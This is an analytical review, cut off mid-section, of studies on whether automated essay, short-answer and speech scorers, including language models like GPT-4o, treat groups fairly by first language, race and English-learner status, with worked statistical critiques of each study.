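### Higher scores for the weaker group

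*Algorithmic Fairness in Automatic Short Answer Scoring* (Andersen, Mang and colleagues, 2025) tested machine scoring on written answers to reading questions from the 2015 German round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. It compared several ways of representing an answer's meaning as numbers and several ways of classifying the result as correct or incorrect. The most accurate combination showed no discernible gender difference. But pupils who mainly spoke a foreign language at home, a group with lower reading performance, received slightly higher scores than their answers deserved, a statistically significant difference.

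The researchers' explanation has nothing to do with how these pupils write. The machine recognised incorrect answers less reliably than correct ones, so a group with more incorrect answers received more undeserved credit. The effect on a group's results is:

machine's share correct − true share correct = (share of answers incorrect × rate of undeserved credit) − (share of answers correct × rate of missed credit)

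Suppose the machine accepts 15% of incorrect answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, whoever wrote them. It would mark 71% of answers as correct in a group that gets 70% right, and 55% in a group that gets 50% right, so the gap between the groups would fall from 20 percentage points to 16.

The weaker group's scores would rise relative to the stronger group's even if the machine rejected more correct answers than it accepted incorrect ones. The gap always shrinks by the true gap multiplied by the sum of the two error rates, here 20 × 0.20, or 4 points. A fair machine's mistakes therefore narrow the difference between a strong and a weak group, and only greater accuracy can correct this.

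Andersen and colleagues found larger differences on individual questions. The size of the bias on a question depended on the machine's accuracy, the pupils' performance, the variety of wording in their answers and the question's difficulty. The total score could therefore have a small bias even if a few questions had a large one.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer and Ariely, 2026) compared automated scorers and found that all the models did well on fully correct and fully incorrect answers but much worse on partly correct ones. Human raters agreed with each other about equally well on answers of every quality. Among the models, the drop on partly correct answers was largest in prompted language models that had seen few scored examples and smallest in models fine-tuned on the task. Pupils whose understanding is still developing give many partly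 correct answers, so their scores would contain more error. It is unclear from these results whether the errors would raise or lower their scores.

### Little bias in a French certification test

The French study comes closest to the conditions of a high-stakes language test. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) examined the Test de connaissance du français (TCF), which people take for purposes such as French citizenship or immigration to Canada. They trained eight kinds of model using 27,683 essays, all built on CamemBERT, a French language model. Most also received measurements such as the number of errors and the range of vocabulary. On the six-level European language scale, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2, the models reached a QWK of 0.88 or 0.89.

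The researchers found no bias by first language on any of the three measures that Loukina and colleagues proposed: overall score accuracy, overall score difference and conditional score difference. But among 791 essays that two human raters had placed two levels apart, first language explained up to 20% of the variation in squared errors, 15% of the variation in the errors themselves and 11% after matching on the human score.

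Wilkens and colleagues describe this bias as small. The percentages may largely be due to chance, though they would be serious if they were reliable. The researchers trained ten versions of each model, each on a different part of the data, and report a bias in only one. If they tested each version on its own tenth of the 791 essays, language would explain about 9% of the variation on average even if it had no effect, because eight language categories can fit a good deal of random variation in 79 essays.

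They also tested the models on 961 further essays, each rated by at least 9 people and some by as many as 55. They found no bias, and the best model agreed with the pooled human score at least as well as individual raters did. This is strong evidence about accuracy, since an average over so many raters contains little error, but weaker evidence about particular groups. They classify people by the language they use most in daily life, so someone who grew up speaking Kabyle but now mostly uses French counts as a French speaker. They also put every language other than English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Kabyle, Portuguese and Russian into a single group, so a contrast between European and East Asian languages like the one in Gayed's data would be hard to see.

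Automated scoring may also be unfair to groups that differ in something other than first language. The best model relied heavily on spelling to identify beginners. One candidate wrote "mont sanc" for "mon sac" (my bag) and "cate d'idantite" for "carte d'identité" (identity card), and the model gave the essay a beginner's level although human raters judged the writer well above it. Another wrote "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of an unfamiliar keyboard or poor eyesight. People who learned French mainly by ear might often make spelling errors like the first candidate's, whatever their first language, and a check by language group would miss any resulting unfairness.

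### Why the direction changes

| Study | Task | Scorer | Comparison with human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gayed | English essays | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | Within each human band | European languages above East Asian |
| Liu, Qi and Lu | English essays | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Group averages | All four groups too high, German most |
| Andersen and colleagues | Answers to reading questions in German | Classifier using the answer's meaning | Correct and incorrect marks by group | Pupils speaking another language at home too high |
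| Wilkens and colleagues | French essays | Eight models built on CamemBERT | Averages, squared errors and matched scores | No overall bias |

Noise in the scores accounts for much of this disagreement. Matching essays on a human score tends to make the stronger group look favoured, as in Gayed's study, while the weaker group tends to look favoured when group averages are compared, as in the PISA data. A single machine that treats every essay alike could therefore appear to favour European writers on Gayed's measure and East Asian writers when averages are compared.

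Both effects should be smaller in the French data. Wilkens and colleagues balanced the main collection by level and language, which should make the groups more similar in proficiency, and dropped essays whose ratings did not establish a clear level. The smaller collection reflected the real mix of candidates, but its scores came from so many raters that they contained little error.

The task also matters. In a language test, accurate grammar and a wide vocabulary are part of what the rubric rewards, so a machine can weigh them too heavily and still agree fairly well with raters. A reading question tests only whether the pupil understood the text. A machine that took grammar into account there would mark pupils with another home language too low, but Andersen and colleagues found the reverse.

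Noise does not explain everything, because it would have lowered the German average in the study by Liu, Qi and Lu. Automated scorers also respond to different features of essays. E-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores than human raters did, probably because of memorised text, while Gayed's model had an offset of −0.23 for Chinese speakers. A programme therefore cannot use studies of other engines to work out which groups its own engine favours.

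### Accent and the transcript

A speaking test gives the machine another chance to go wrong, because most engines need a transcript before they can judge what someone said. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (2026) describes three common designs:

- A feature-based engine measures properties of the recording and the transcript, such as speed, pronunciation and range of vocabulary. ETS's SpeechRater and the scorer for Linguaskill, a Cambridge test, are of this kind.
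- A text-based scorer applies a language model to the transcript alone.
- An audio-based scorer works directly from the recording.

Suppose a test taker says "She worked with eight students last year" but barely pronounces the ends of words, and the speech recogniser writes "She work with a student last year". The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

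Three of the seven words are wrong, an error rate of 43%. The transcript also contains a grammatical error that the speaker may not have made, so an engine that measures both pronunciation and grammar would take off marks twice for the same thing. A human rater who understood the sentence might take off a little for pronunciation and nothing for grammar.

Recognition errors can also help a speaker. Hesitation is a sign of limited fluency, and *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research showing that second-language learners say "um" and "er" more than twice as often as native speakers. It also cites a finding that Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words. If the recogniser drops the hesitations, a text-based scorer gets a transcript that is smoother than the speech the rater heard.

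An audio-based scorer avoids transcription errors, but its input includes the speaker's accent. If an accent is common among low-scoring speakers in the training data, the model could learn to treat it as a sign of weak English. A text-based scorer cannot do this directly, because it gives identical transcripts the same score.

### Two studies of American pupils

The most detailed evidence on accent comes from two somewhat old studies of ELPA21, an English test used in seven American states for pupils learning the language. People scored all the spoken answers in the actual test. The researchers later built machine scorers that used BERT, an early language model from Google, to score transcripts.

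Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, first examined one short question for pupils in grades 2 and 3, aged about seven to nine. Half of the answers lasted under five seconds. The researchers tested for DIF by checking whether the question was harder, or separated strong and weak pupils less well, for speakers of six other home languages than for equally proficient Spanish speakers. They found no statistically significant difference in the machine scores or the human scores. The closest result was for Vietnamese speakers, with a p-value of 0.0025. The threshold for significance was 0.0018, which was strict because the study made 14 comparisons.

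The study excluded 642 of the 10,147 answers (6%) because Google's speech recogniser returned an empty transcript for them. Some of these recordings were silent, but in others the pupil had spoken too quietly for the recogniser to pick up. A real test has to give these pupils a score. If quiet speech were more common in one language group, scoring empty transcripts as zero would create a bias that this analysis could not detect.

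The second study was much larger. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, analysed 15,000 pupils with ten first languages or groups of related languages. Each pupil answered a short, a medium and a long question. The researchers matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing results, so bias in the speaking scores could not distort the matching. They calculated DIF in four steps:

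1. Divide the pupils into ten bands by their results in listening, reading and writing.
2. In each band, subtract the Spanish speakers' average speaking score from the other group's average.
3. Average these differences, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the other group.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the speaking scores.

ETS and other testing organisations classify a DIF value below 0.17 as weak, one from 0.17 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as strong. For pupils in grades 9 to 12, aged about 14 to 18, the human scores had an average DIF of 0.196 across the nine comparisons with Spanish speakers, ignoring direction. The average for machine scores was 0.025 higher, a statistically significant but very small increase. The researchers found no significant difference between machine and human scores for any single language.

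The figure of 0.196 does not show that the raters were biased. Pupils with equal results in listening, reading and writing may differ in how well they speak, perhaps because some use English more outside school. In the older age group, speakers of nearly every other language did better on speaking than Spanish speakers with matching results. Among the younger pupils, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse. Differences were larger on longer answers, which may reveal more about a pupil's speech. Since the machine learned from the human scores, the increase of 0.025 is more informative about machine scoring.

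Speech recognition accuracy varied far more by first language. In the older group, Amazon's recogniser had an average word error rate of 16.5%, but the rate was 9.1% for Arabic speakers and 26.3% for Vietnamese speakers. Human transcribers of second-language speech typically differ from one another by 15% to 20%, so the average was within the human range, while the rate for Vietnamese speakers was above it.

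These errors seem to have had little effect on the scores. If they had lowered Vietnamese speakers' machine scores much, those scores should have fallen well below the human scores, and Kwako and colleagues found no such drop. This is possibly because they trained the scorer on transcripts from the same recogniser, with the same mix of languages, so it could learn that certain kinds of garbled transcript often came from pupils whom human raters had scored well. A scorer trained on clean text, or used on speakers with an unfamiliar accent, would not have this protection. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only 402 Vietnamese speakers in the older group and used half of the data for training.

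Removing the sound did not reduce the differences between language groups. Winke and colleagues (2013) had earlier found that raters can be more lenient towards speakers whose language background matches their own. A scorer that uses only transcripts does not process accents directly, but it can still reproduce a rater's prejudice if speakers with a certain accent also tend to use certain words, or if the speech recogniser makes characteristic mistakes with that accent.

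### Recent evidence on speech scorers

According to *Beyond WER*, researchers still find that newer recognisers have higher word error rates for non-native accents, and evaluations mostly report a single overall rate. That rate can hide which words are wrong, and missing a name or a place may harm an answer's meaning more than missing an article.

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) shows how difficult it is to check fairness for small groups. It tested a scorer on 130 role-plays of 90 seconds each, by speakers from ten Asian language groups. Speech recognition was worst for the least proficient speakers with the strongest accents. The correlation between machine and human scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across the language groups.

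Small samples could explain much of that range, because the groups had only 4 to 20 speakers. If the true correlation were 0.7 for everyone, a sample of 20 speakers would typically give a figure between about 0.4 and 0.9, and a sample of four could give almost any figure. According to the paper, its data cannot support any guarantee of fairness for a particular first language.

None of these research scorers is used in an operational test, and a test's own speech recogniser may be more or less accurate with its candidates' accents. On speaking, the TOEFL engine agrees with human raters less closely than the raters agree with each other. Accent could explain part of that gap, but a figure for all test takers combined cannot show whether it does.

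To isolate the effect of recognition errors, a testing programme could have people transcribe a sample of recordings for each first language. The engine would then score each answer twice under the same rules, once from the human transcript and once from its own. If Vietnamese speakers scored 0.3 points lower from the machine's transcript and Arabic speakers only 0.1 lower, recognition errors would have lowered the Vietnamese speakers' scores by 0.2 points more. Because the two scores are for the same answer, the result would not depend on matching people by proficiency or on the fairness of human raters.

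## Race and English-learner status in school essays

Most studies of first language concern people taking a test in a language they are still learning. In American school writing tests, however, most pupils grew up speaking English, and researchers usually compare them by race, family income and whether their school classifies them as English learners.

For a long time, researchers lacked the data to study whether automated scoring was fair across race and English-learner status. The standard collection for research on essay scoring was ASAP, 12,976 school essays from a 2012 competition. It contains no information about the writers, so, as *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) points out, nobody can use it to test whether a scorer is fair to particular groups.

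### Two collections that describe the writers

Two newer collections made most of the studies in this section possible. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* introduced PERSUADE 2.0, which has more than 25,000 argumentative essays on 15 topics by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, aged about 11 to 18. Pupils had to use source texts for about half of the essays and relied on their own ideas for the other half, known as independent essays. The collection records each writer's sex and, for most topics, race, English-learner status, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for federal assistance.

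*A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0, a replacement for the old competition data with about 25,000 source-based essays and similar information about the writers. The two collections share some topics, including the case for exploring Venus, so their findings are not fully independent.

Human raters scored the essays in both collections from 1 to 6. In PERSUADE, English learners averaged 2.69 and other pupils 3.35, according to *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024). Pupils from low-income families averaged 2.98 and others 3.65. Group differences this large make rating error a serious problem for anyone who matches pupils on human scores. Two people rated every PERSUADE essay, and their agreement, measured by QWK, was 0.745, but the public version contains only one final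 score. *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not compare its machine scores with true scores, because that requires two ratings for at least some essays.

### GPT-4o and Asian American pupils

The best-known result comes from *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024), in which two ETS researchers studied how well a language model scores essays without seeing scored examples. The Hechinger Report published figures from their June 2024 draft, in which GPT-4o scored PERSUADE's 13,121 independent essays. The model received the same scoring guide as the human raters and no information about the writers. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the exact figures matter less than the problem they illustrate.

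GPT-4o scored the essays lower than the human raters did, with an average of 2.8 against their 3.7. The gap was largest for Asian American pupils, who averaged 4.3 from the raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o. That is a difference of about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic pupils. The researchers did not know why.

One possible reason is that GPT-4o used a narrower range of scores. Humans gave 732 essays a 6, while GPT-4o gave only three essays that score. It also gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that humans had given a 5. If a scorer compresses the scale this way, good essays lose more points than weak ones, and the group with the most good essays has the largest shortfall. Asian American pupils had the highest human average of any group.

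This explanation makes a prediction that the other groups can test. Suppose that compression accounts for the whole of the extra penalty. The averages for all pupils and for Asian American pupils then determine the relationship:

GPT-4o average = 2.8 + 0.67 × (human average − 3.7)

A group with a lower human average should have a smaller shortfall. The following table compares this prediction with the actual results.

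| Group | Human average | Predicted shortfall | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 4.3 | 1.10 | 1.1 |
| White | about 3.8 | 0.93 | about 0.87 |
| Black and Hispanic | about 3.5 | 0.83 | about 0.95 |

The figures for white, Black and Hispanic pupils are estimates. The average human scores come from published averages for the whole collection, with the source-based essays removed. The shortfalls come from a reader's calculation, posted below the article, that GPT-4o's average score was 77% of the human average for white pupils and 73% for Black and Hispanic pupils.

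The prediction fits Asian American pupils only because the formula uses their average. It fails for Black and Hispanic pupils, who should have lost fewer points than white pupils but seem to have lost slightly more. A different form of compression would not fix this, since any scale that takes more points from better essays predicts the same order. Compression may therefore explain the widely reported penalty for Asian American pupils while masking a smaller one, of roughly 0.1 points, for Black and Hispanic pupils. The estimates are too rough to establish this second penalty, but the possibility shows why a group's raw shortfall can be a poor guide to whether it is treated unfairly.

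If compression were the only problem, equally good essays would still get equal scores regardless of the writer's race. But a fixed cut-off would still hurt the strongest writers, for example if a school offered an advanced class only to students who scored at least 5.

Johnson and Zhang had given GPT-4o no scored essays. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave the same model one example for each score and told it what percentage of essays received that score. It then scored about 5,200 ASAP 2.0 essays that had never been public. Most of the harshness disappeared, and each group's average was fairly close to its human average. The scores were still compressed. GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than humans did and no 6s, although it had been told that 0.61% of essays earned a 6, or about 32 in a set this size.

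Burleigh and colleagues, most of whom work for the organisation that helped create ASAP 2.0, concluded that demographic bias was minimal. Their main tests are weak evidence for this because they compare machine scores between groups. For instance, Black pupils scored 0.71 standard deviations below Asian pupils, but that gap could reflect the quality of the essays. Human scores for PERSUADE's source-based essays show a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the same groups.

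In a further analysis, the researchers compared machine and human averages within each group and found only small differences. But they counted a difference as practically important only if it reached 0.5 standard deviations, five times the limit of 0.10 in the 2012 thresholds, so a scorer could fail those thresholds badly and still pass this test.

Other engines have favoured Asian American pupils. The Hechinger Report describes a scorer based on BERT, built for a 2021 competition, that scored their answers on a reading test higher than humans did.

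### Small gaps in fine-tuned models

Kwako and Ormerod, of the testing company Cambium Assessment, fine-tuned XLNet, a language model from 2019, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 10,356 others. Its scores had a QWK of 0.864 with the human scores and almost the same average. They then compared groups among essays with the same human score, which is the approach behind the conditional score difference.

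Among pupils with the same human score, XLNet scored Black pupils 0.07 standard deviations lower than white pupils and girls 0.06 higher than boys. Kwako and Ormerod reported that only these two differences were statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons. The gaps for English learners and low-income pupils were larger, at 0.10, but less certain. They concluded that XLNet slightly magnified the differences in human scores.

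Rating error is another possible explanation, because matching on noisy human scores makes even a perfect machine appear to favour the stronger group. In PERSUADE, the reliability of the human scores is about 0.75 if the final score is as noisy as one rating and about 0.85 if it is as precise as the average of two. The last column of the table shows the false gap that the earlier formula gives for each value, assuming scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

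| Comparison | Difference in human averages (points) | XLNet's gap at equal human scores (SD) | Gap from rating error alone (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | +0.23 | +0.06 | +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Black and white | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.04 to −0.07 |
| Hispanic and white | −0.34 | −0.06 | −0.05 to −0.08 |
| Asian and white | about +0.53 | +0.07 | +0.07 to +0.12 |
| English learners and others | −0.66 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.15 |
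| Low-income and others | −0.67 | −0.10 | −0.09 to −0.15 |
| Disabled and others | −0.61 | −0.07 | −0.08 to −0.14 |

The table includes one correction to Kwako and Ormerod's figures. They list an average of 3.37 for Asian pupils, but ETS researchers found averages of 4.3 on the independent essays and 3.2 on the source-based ones, which imply the overall average of about 3.95 used here.

Rating error alone would produce gaps of about the observed size in every row, so XLNet may have reproduced the differences in the human scores without magnifying them. It may still have been unfair, because a small bias could go undetected in these figures and the raters may have been unfair to some groups. Releasing both original ratings would allow researchers to determine whether XLNet had such a small bias.

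Group averages, which rating error does not distort in this way, also suggest small differences between racial groups. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) fine-tuned a small version of the language model DeBERTa on 10,875 of PERSUADE's source-based essays. On average, the model scored every racial group higher than the raters did, from 0.15 standard deviations higher for white pupils to 0.18 for a combined category of smaller groups. All five increases exceed the 0.10 limit, but they differ from each other by at most 0.03.

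Badola and colleagues suggest that the model did best on white pupils because they wrote 47% of the training essays. But the model's agreement with raters and its average error were nearly the same for Hispanic pupils, who wrote 28% of the essays, and Asian pupils, who wrote 4%.

Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, report a much larger penalty for the best writers among English learners. They combined ASAP 2.0 with ELLIPSE, a collection written entirely by English learners, and converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Among essays that humans had scored above 0.8, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model scored English learners 0.10 lower than native speakers, relative to their human scores, which is equivalent to half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. The gap was 0.20 with RoBERTa, an older model.

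Combining the collections may have created much of this gap. About two-thirds of the English learners' essays came from ELLIPSE, whose scores measure proficiency in English, while ASAP 2.0's scores measure the quality of an argument based on sources, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing in both. Selecting essays with high human scores also selects some that raters scored too high by chance, and these make up a larger share of the high scorers in a group with a lower average. Comparing essays only within ASAP 2.0, which has about 3,300 by English learners, would avoid the first problem.

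### English learners in the early grades

PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0 contain no essays by younger children, but Huang and Wilson studied 541 essays by third and fourth graders, about 40% of whom were English learners. The table shows their results for PEG and for the language models prompted with five scored examples. Errors are in points on a scale from 6 to 30, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

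| Scorer | QWK, other pupils | QWK, English learners | Extra error for English learners (points) | Variation explained at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.80 | 0.69 | +0.69* | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 1.0%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | −0.35 | 1.6%* |

PEG's scores for English learners were further from the human scores, by an average of 0.69 points. The language models' errors were slightly smaller for English learners than for other pupils, but the difference was not significant. The models' QWK was still lower for English learners, perhaps because those pupils' scores varied less.

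The last column gives the share of the variation in errors that English-learner status explains among pupils with the same human score. Huang and Wilson conclude from it that the language models had subtler inequities that PEG did not. The evidence for this difference is weak. Status explained 0.9% of the variation for Gemini and 0.6% for PEG, a gap of only 0.3 percentage points, although only the Gemini result was statistically significant.

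The analysis also used the absolute size of each error, so the results do not show whether English learners' scores were too high or too low.

Chance does not explain the findings as a whole. The study made 84 comparisons between machine and human scores, covering six qualities of writing and the total. Of these, 29 were significant, while chance would produce about four. But the comparisons overlap heavily, because they use the same essays and the total is the sum of the six qualities. All the pupils also came from one school district in 2017–18 and wrote on one of two topics. Too few essays had a second human score to allow a reliable correction for rating error.

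### Short science answers

A science test is a stricter test of fairness to English learners, because their English should not affect the score at all. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, examined 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, each scored from 0 to 2. They wanted to know whether the mix of pupils in the training data affects the scores, so they trained four versions of BERT for each question:

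- one on answers by English learners only;
- one on answers by other pupils only;
- one on the natural mix, with about 15% English learners;
- one on equal numbers from both groups.

For each question, all four versions had training sets of the same size. The researchers measured the gap between the average scores of English learners and other pupils, and compared it with the same gap in the human scores.

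On six questions with about 30,000 answers by English learners, BERT matched the human score about 93% of the time. The gap between English learners and other students was almost the same as in the human scores, whichever training set the researchers used. Another five questions had more than 1,000 answers by English learners, and again no difference was significant. This second result means little, because the statistical test used for the gaps cannot reach significance with only five questions, however large the differences are.

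The mix mattered on the ten questions with only about 200 answers by English learners. The table gives the median across these questions.

| Scored by | Agreement with human score | Gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 0.49 |
| BERT, natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
| BERT, other pupils only | 74% | 0.43 |
| BERT, equal numbers | 76% | 0.37 |
| BERT, English learners only | 54% | 0.14 |

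The version trained only on English learners had the smallest gap and was the least accurate. Its gap was small largely because it separated good answers from bad ones poorly, like the scorer that assigns random numbers. The version trained on equal numbers of English learners and other pupils is harder to interpret. It was as accurate as the version trained on the natural mix but narrowed the gap by about a quarter. If the human scores were fair, it must have given English learners too much credit or other pupils too little.

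Guo and colleagues conclude that the scorers do not distort the gap when trained on enough data in natural proportions. But human scores were again the standard, so the comparison could not show whether the raters themselves penalized correct science written in imperfect English.

### Whether a scorer can tell who wrote an essay

Most automated scorers receive only the text, so they can treat groups differently only if the text reveals something about the writer. Kwako and Ormerod tested whether an XLNet essay-scoring model contained such information. XLNet turns an essay into a list of numbers, which its last layer combines into a score. The researchers kept the earlier layers unchanged and trained a new last layer to predict the writer's group instead.

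Kappa measured how well the model predicted each pupil characteristic, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect prediction. It was below 0.4 on every topic for race, sex, income and disability. The one strong result was for English-learner status in essays about distance learning, where kappa reached 0.75. About a quarter of the pupils who wrote on that topic were English learners, compared with 3% to 7% on the other independent topics, so the model had many more examples to learn from.

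Race is difficult to infer from an essay. Badola and colleagues trained a small model to predict it, and the model was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 44% for always answering "white". They also gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays at once, all by writers from the same group and with the same human score, and asked each model to name the group before writing new essays in the same style. About a third of the new essays were labelled correctly, compared with a fifth expected from random guessing among five equally common groups. GPT-4o labelled 53% correctly when the examples were by white pupils and 12% when they were by Hispanic pupils.

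A scorer that can identify a student's group well does not necessarily use group membership to score essays. English learners write lower-scoring essays on average, so the numbers that an accurate and perfectly fair scorer uses to judge quality will also partly indicate who is an English learner. Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that they could not tell whether XLNet used group membership when it scored.

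Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested whether GPT-4o's errors in scoring essays were related to its guesses about the writers' demographics. They used 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In three separate sessions, GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, guessed the writer's sex, and scored the essay.

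GPT-4o did not predict the writer's sex for about 92% of the essays. It almost always predicted language background and was correct 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate on five of the six topics, where at least 93% of the writers were native English speakers. These results therefore give limited support to Yang and colleagues' view that GPT-4o can infer language background from an essay. On the topic of phones at school, it must have labelled at least 130 native speakers as non-native, although the sample contained only 32 non-native speakers. Distance learning was the only topic on which GPT-4o was more accurate (86%) than always answering "native" (75%).

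Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct, because PERSUADE records whether a school currently classifies a pupil as an English learner. A pupil who learned English as a second language and has since mastered it would count as a native speaker.

The main finding was that scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when GPT-4o had correctly identified them as non-native. The researchers' regression implies the following average errors, in points. The wrong-guess group includes a few essays for which GPT-4o gave no guess.

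| Writer | GPT-4o guessed native | GPT-4o guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speaker | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Scoring errors were larger for both groups when GPT-4o classified the writer as a non-native speaker. The model's inference about the writer may influence the score. Essays with many grammatical errors may also both look non-native and be harder to score accurately. The study does not separate these explanations. It also does not report which score was subtracted from the other, so it is unclear whether the essays that looked non-native received too many points or too few.

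### Telling the model who the writer is

A more direct test is to give a model the same essay several times and change only the description of the writer. Any consistent difference in the scores must then come from the description.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes a test by Warr that paired identical writing samples with descriptions of eighth graders who differed in race, social class and type of school. ChatGPT 3.5's scores varied slightly with the descriptions. Burleigh and colleagues mention an earlier study in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to pupils described as Black or white than to pupils described as Hispanic or with no race stated, so it did not simply favor white pupils. Both studies tested models that are no longer current.

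*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment*, presented in March 2026, used writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16 who had taken part in a mental health study. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each sample out of 100 under four conditions: the text alone, the text with the writer's demographic details, the text with a rubric, and the text with both. Adding demographic details raised scores by an average of 2.2 points, and adding the rubric lowered them by 3.0. With both, scores were about the same as for the text alone.

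The researchers suggest that newer models may inflate scores for marginalised groups to appear fair. Their figures do not support this well. White pupils gained 1.7 points, almost as much as Hispanic pupils, who gained 1.8. The changes for Black and Asian pupils were not significant, though this may only reflect their small numbers. The study compared scores given with each pupil's details to scores given without them. To isolate the effect of race, the researchers would have had to describe the same writer as white in one run and as Black in another. They also invented some of the details, because the original study had not recorded social class or religion.

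A pupil's stated identity can also change the comments a model writes. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) examined this effect in language models. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, pupils described as white received more comments on argument, evidence and clarity. The models addressed girls more affectionately and gave more direct criticism to pupils described as high-achieving than to those described as unmotivated. If some pupils get praise where others get advice on their arguments, their writing may improve at different rates even if their scores are fair.

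Tests that state a pupil's identity matter most for teachers whose chatbot has information about their pupils. A testing programme can avoid bias from stated identities by sending the model only the essay. But the model could still be biased by signs of race or English-learner status in the writing itself, and these tests cannot detect that bias.

### Models released in 2026

There appears to be no published study of whether any model released in 2026 scores school essays differently by race or English-learner status. The newest models in the studies above, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are from 2025, and schools now have access to much more capable ones.

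Recent research on scoring has often focused on questions other than race and English-learner status. *RubricWorld* (November 2026) tests a method for improving the rubrics that language models use, with ASAP 2.0 as part of the test data. It notes that average results can hide unequal errors across groups but leaves users of the method to check for them, although ASAP 2.0 contains the information needed to do so.

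Better accuracy should reduce the gaps caused by noise and compression, but it would not remove a penalty learned from human raters. Results for one model also may not apply to another. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on marking university work and found that agreement with human markers depended on the model, the prompt and the institution. A school that wants to know how a current model treats its English learners would have to test that model on its own pupils' essays, with the prompt it plans to use.

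## Standardisation and legitimate variation in writing

Comparing groups can show that a scorer gives English learners lower scores than human raters do, but not whether the features the scorer marks down deserve a lower score. If it takes off marks for a missing verb ending, someone has to decide whether the test should treat that as an error or as acceptable variation.

*NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations* (Kim, Passonneau and colleagues, 2025) gives this example of non-standard grammar, slightly shortened here: "When the cart go down the hill, the kinetic energy begin to increase." Standard English requires "goes" and "begins". The writer might still be learning English, might speak a dialect in which these verbs take no ending, or might have been in a hurry. A scorer that receives only the text can't distinguish between these possibilities.

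### One sentence on three tests

On an English proficiency test, missing verb endings count against the writer because verb agreement is part of what the test measures. The TOEFL rubric reserves its top score for responses with almost no grammatical errors. The penalty should still be proportionate, because two slips that leave the meaning clear don't show that the writer's vocabulary is poor or the answer is irrelevant.

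The writer's background can matter even in tests of English proficiency. More than two million pupils a year take the WIDA tests, which identify those who need support with English and track their progress, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Missing word endings are not a sign that a pupil who grew up speaking African American English needs this support. When researchers asked educators about automated scoring, which WIDA had not adopted at the time, the educators frequently raised concerns about bias related to linguistic background.

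Whether raters may deduct marks for the endings in an argumentative essay depends on the rubric. The GRE lists control of standard written English as one of several qualities, so its raters may take the endings into account, but they should not think less of the writer's reasons because of them. A rubric that covers only claims, reasons and evidence gives no grounds for a deduction.

Specialists find it hard to agree on how to score dialect features, apparently even when they recognise them as dialect. In *Redefining Correctness in Writing Assessments*, a study presented in April 2026, nine experts answered questions about features of non-mainstream American English over three rounds. They reached high agreement on how to classify 75% of the features, most often as language variation, but on how to score only 40% of them.

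In a science explanation, the verb endings should not affect the mark. A cart going downhill does gain kinetic energy, so the sentence should earn the same marks as it would with "goes" and "begins". The pupil should lose marks for grammar only if it makes the scientific claim unclear, for example if a missing word leaves the reader unsure whether the energy rises or falls.

A departure from standard English is an error for a test's purposes if the construct includes control of the standard form, or if a competent reader can't work out the meaning. The second condition can be hard to apply because a reader may be competent in one variety of English and not in another.

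### The case for one fixed standard

Scores are comparable only if raters judge everyone's work in the same way. Nine specialists couldn't agree on how to score most dialect features, so hundreds of raters deciding for themselves would probably agree even less, and a writer's score would depend on who marked the essay.

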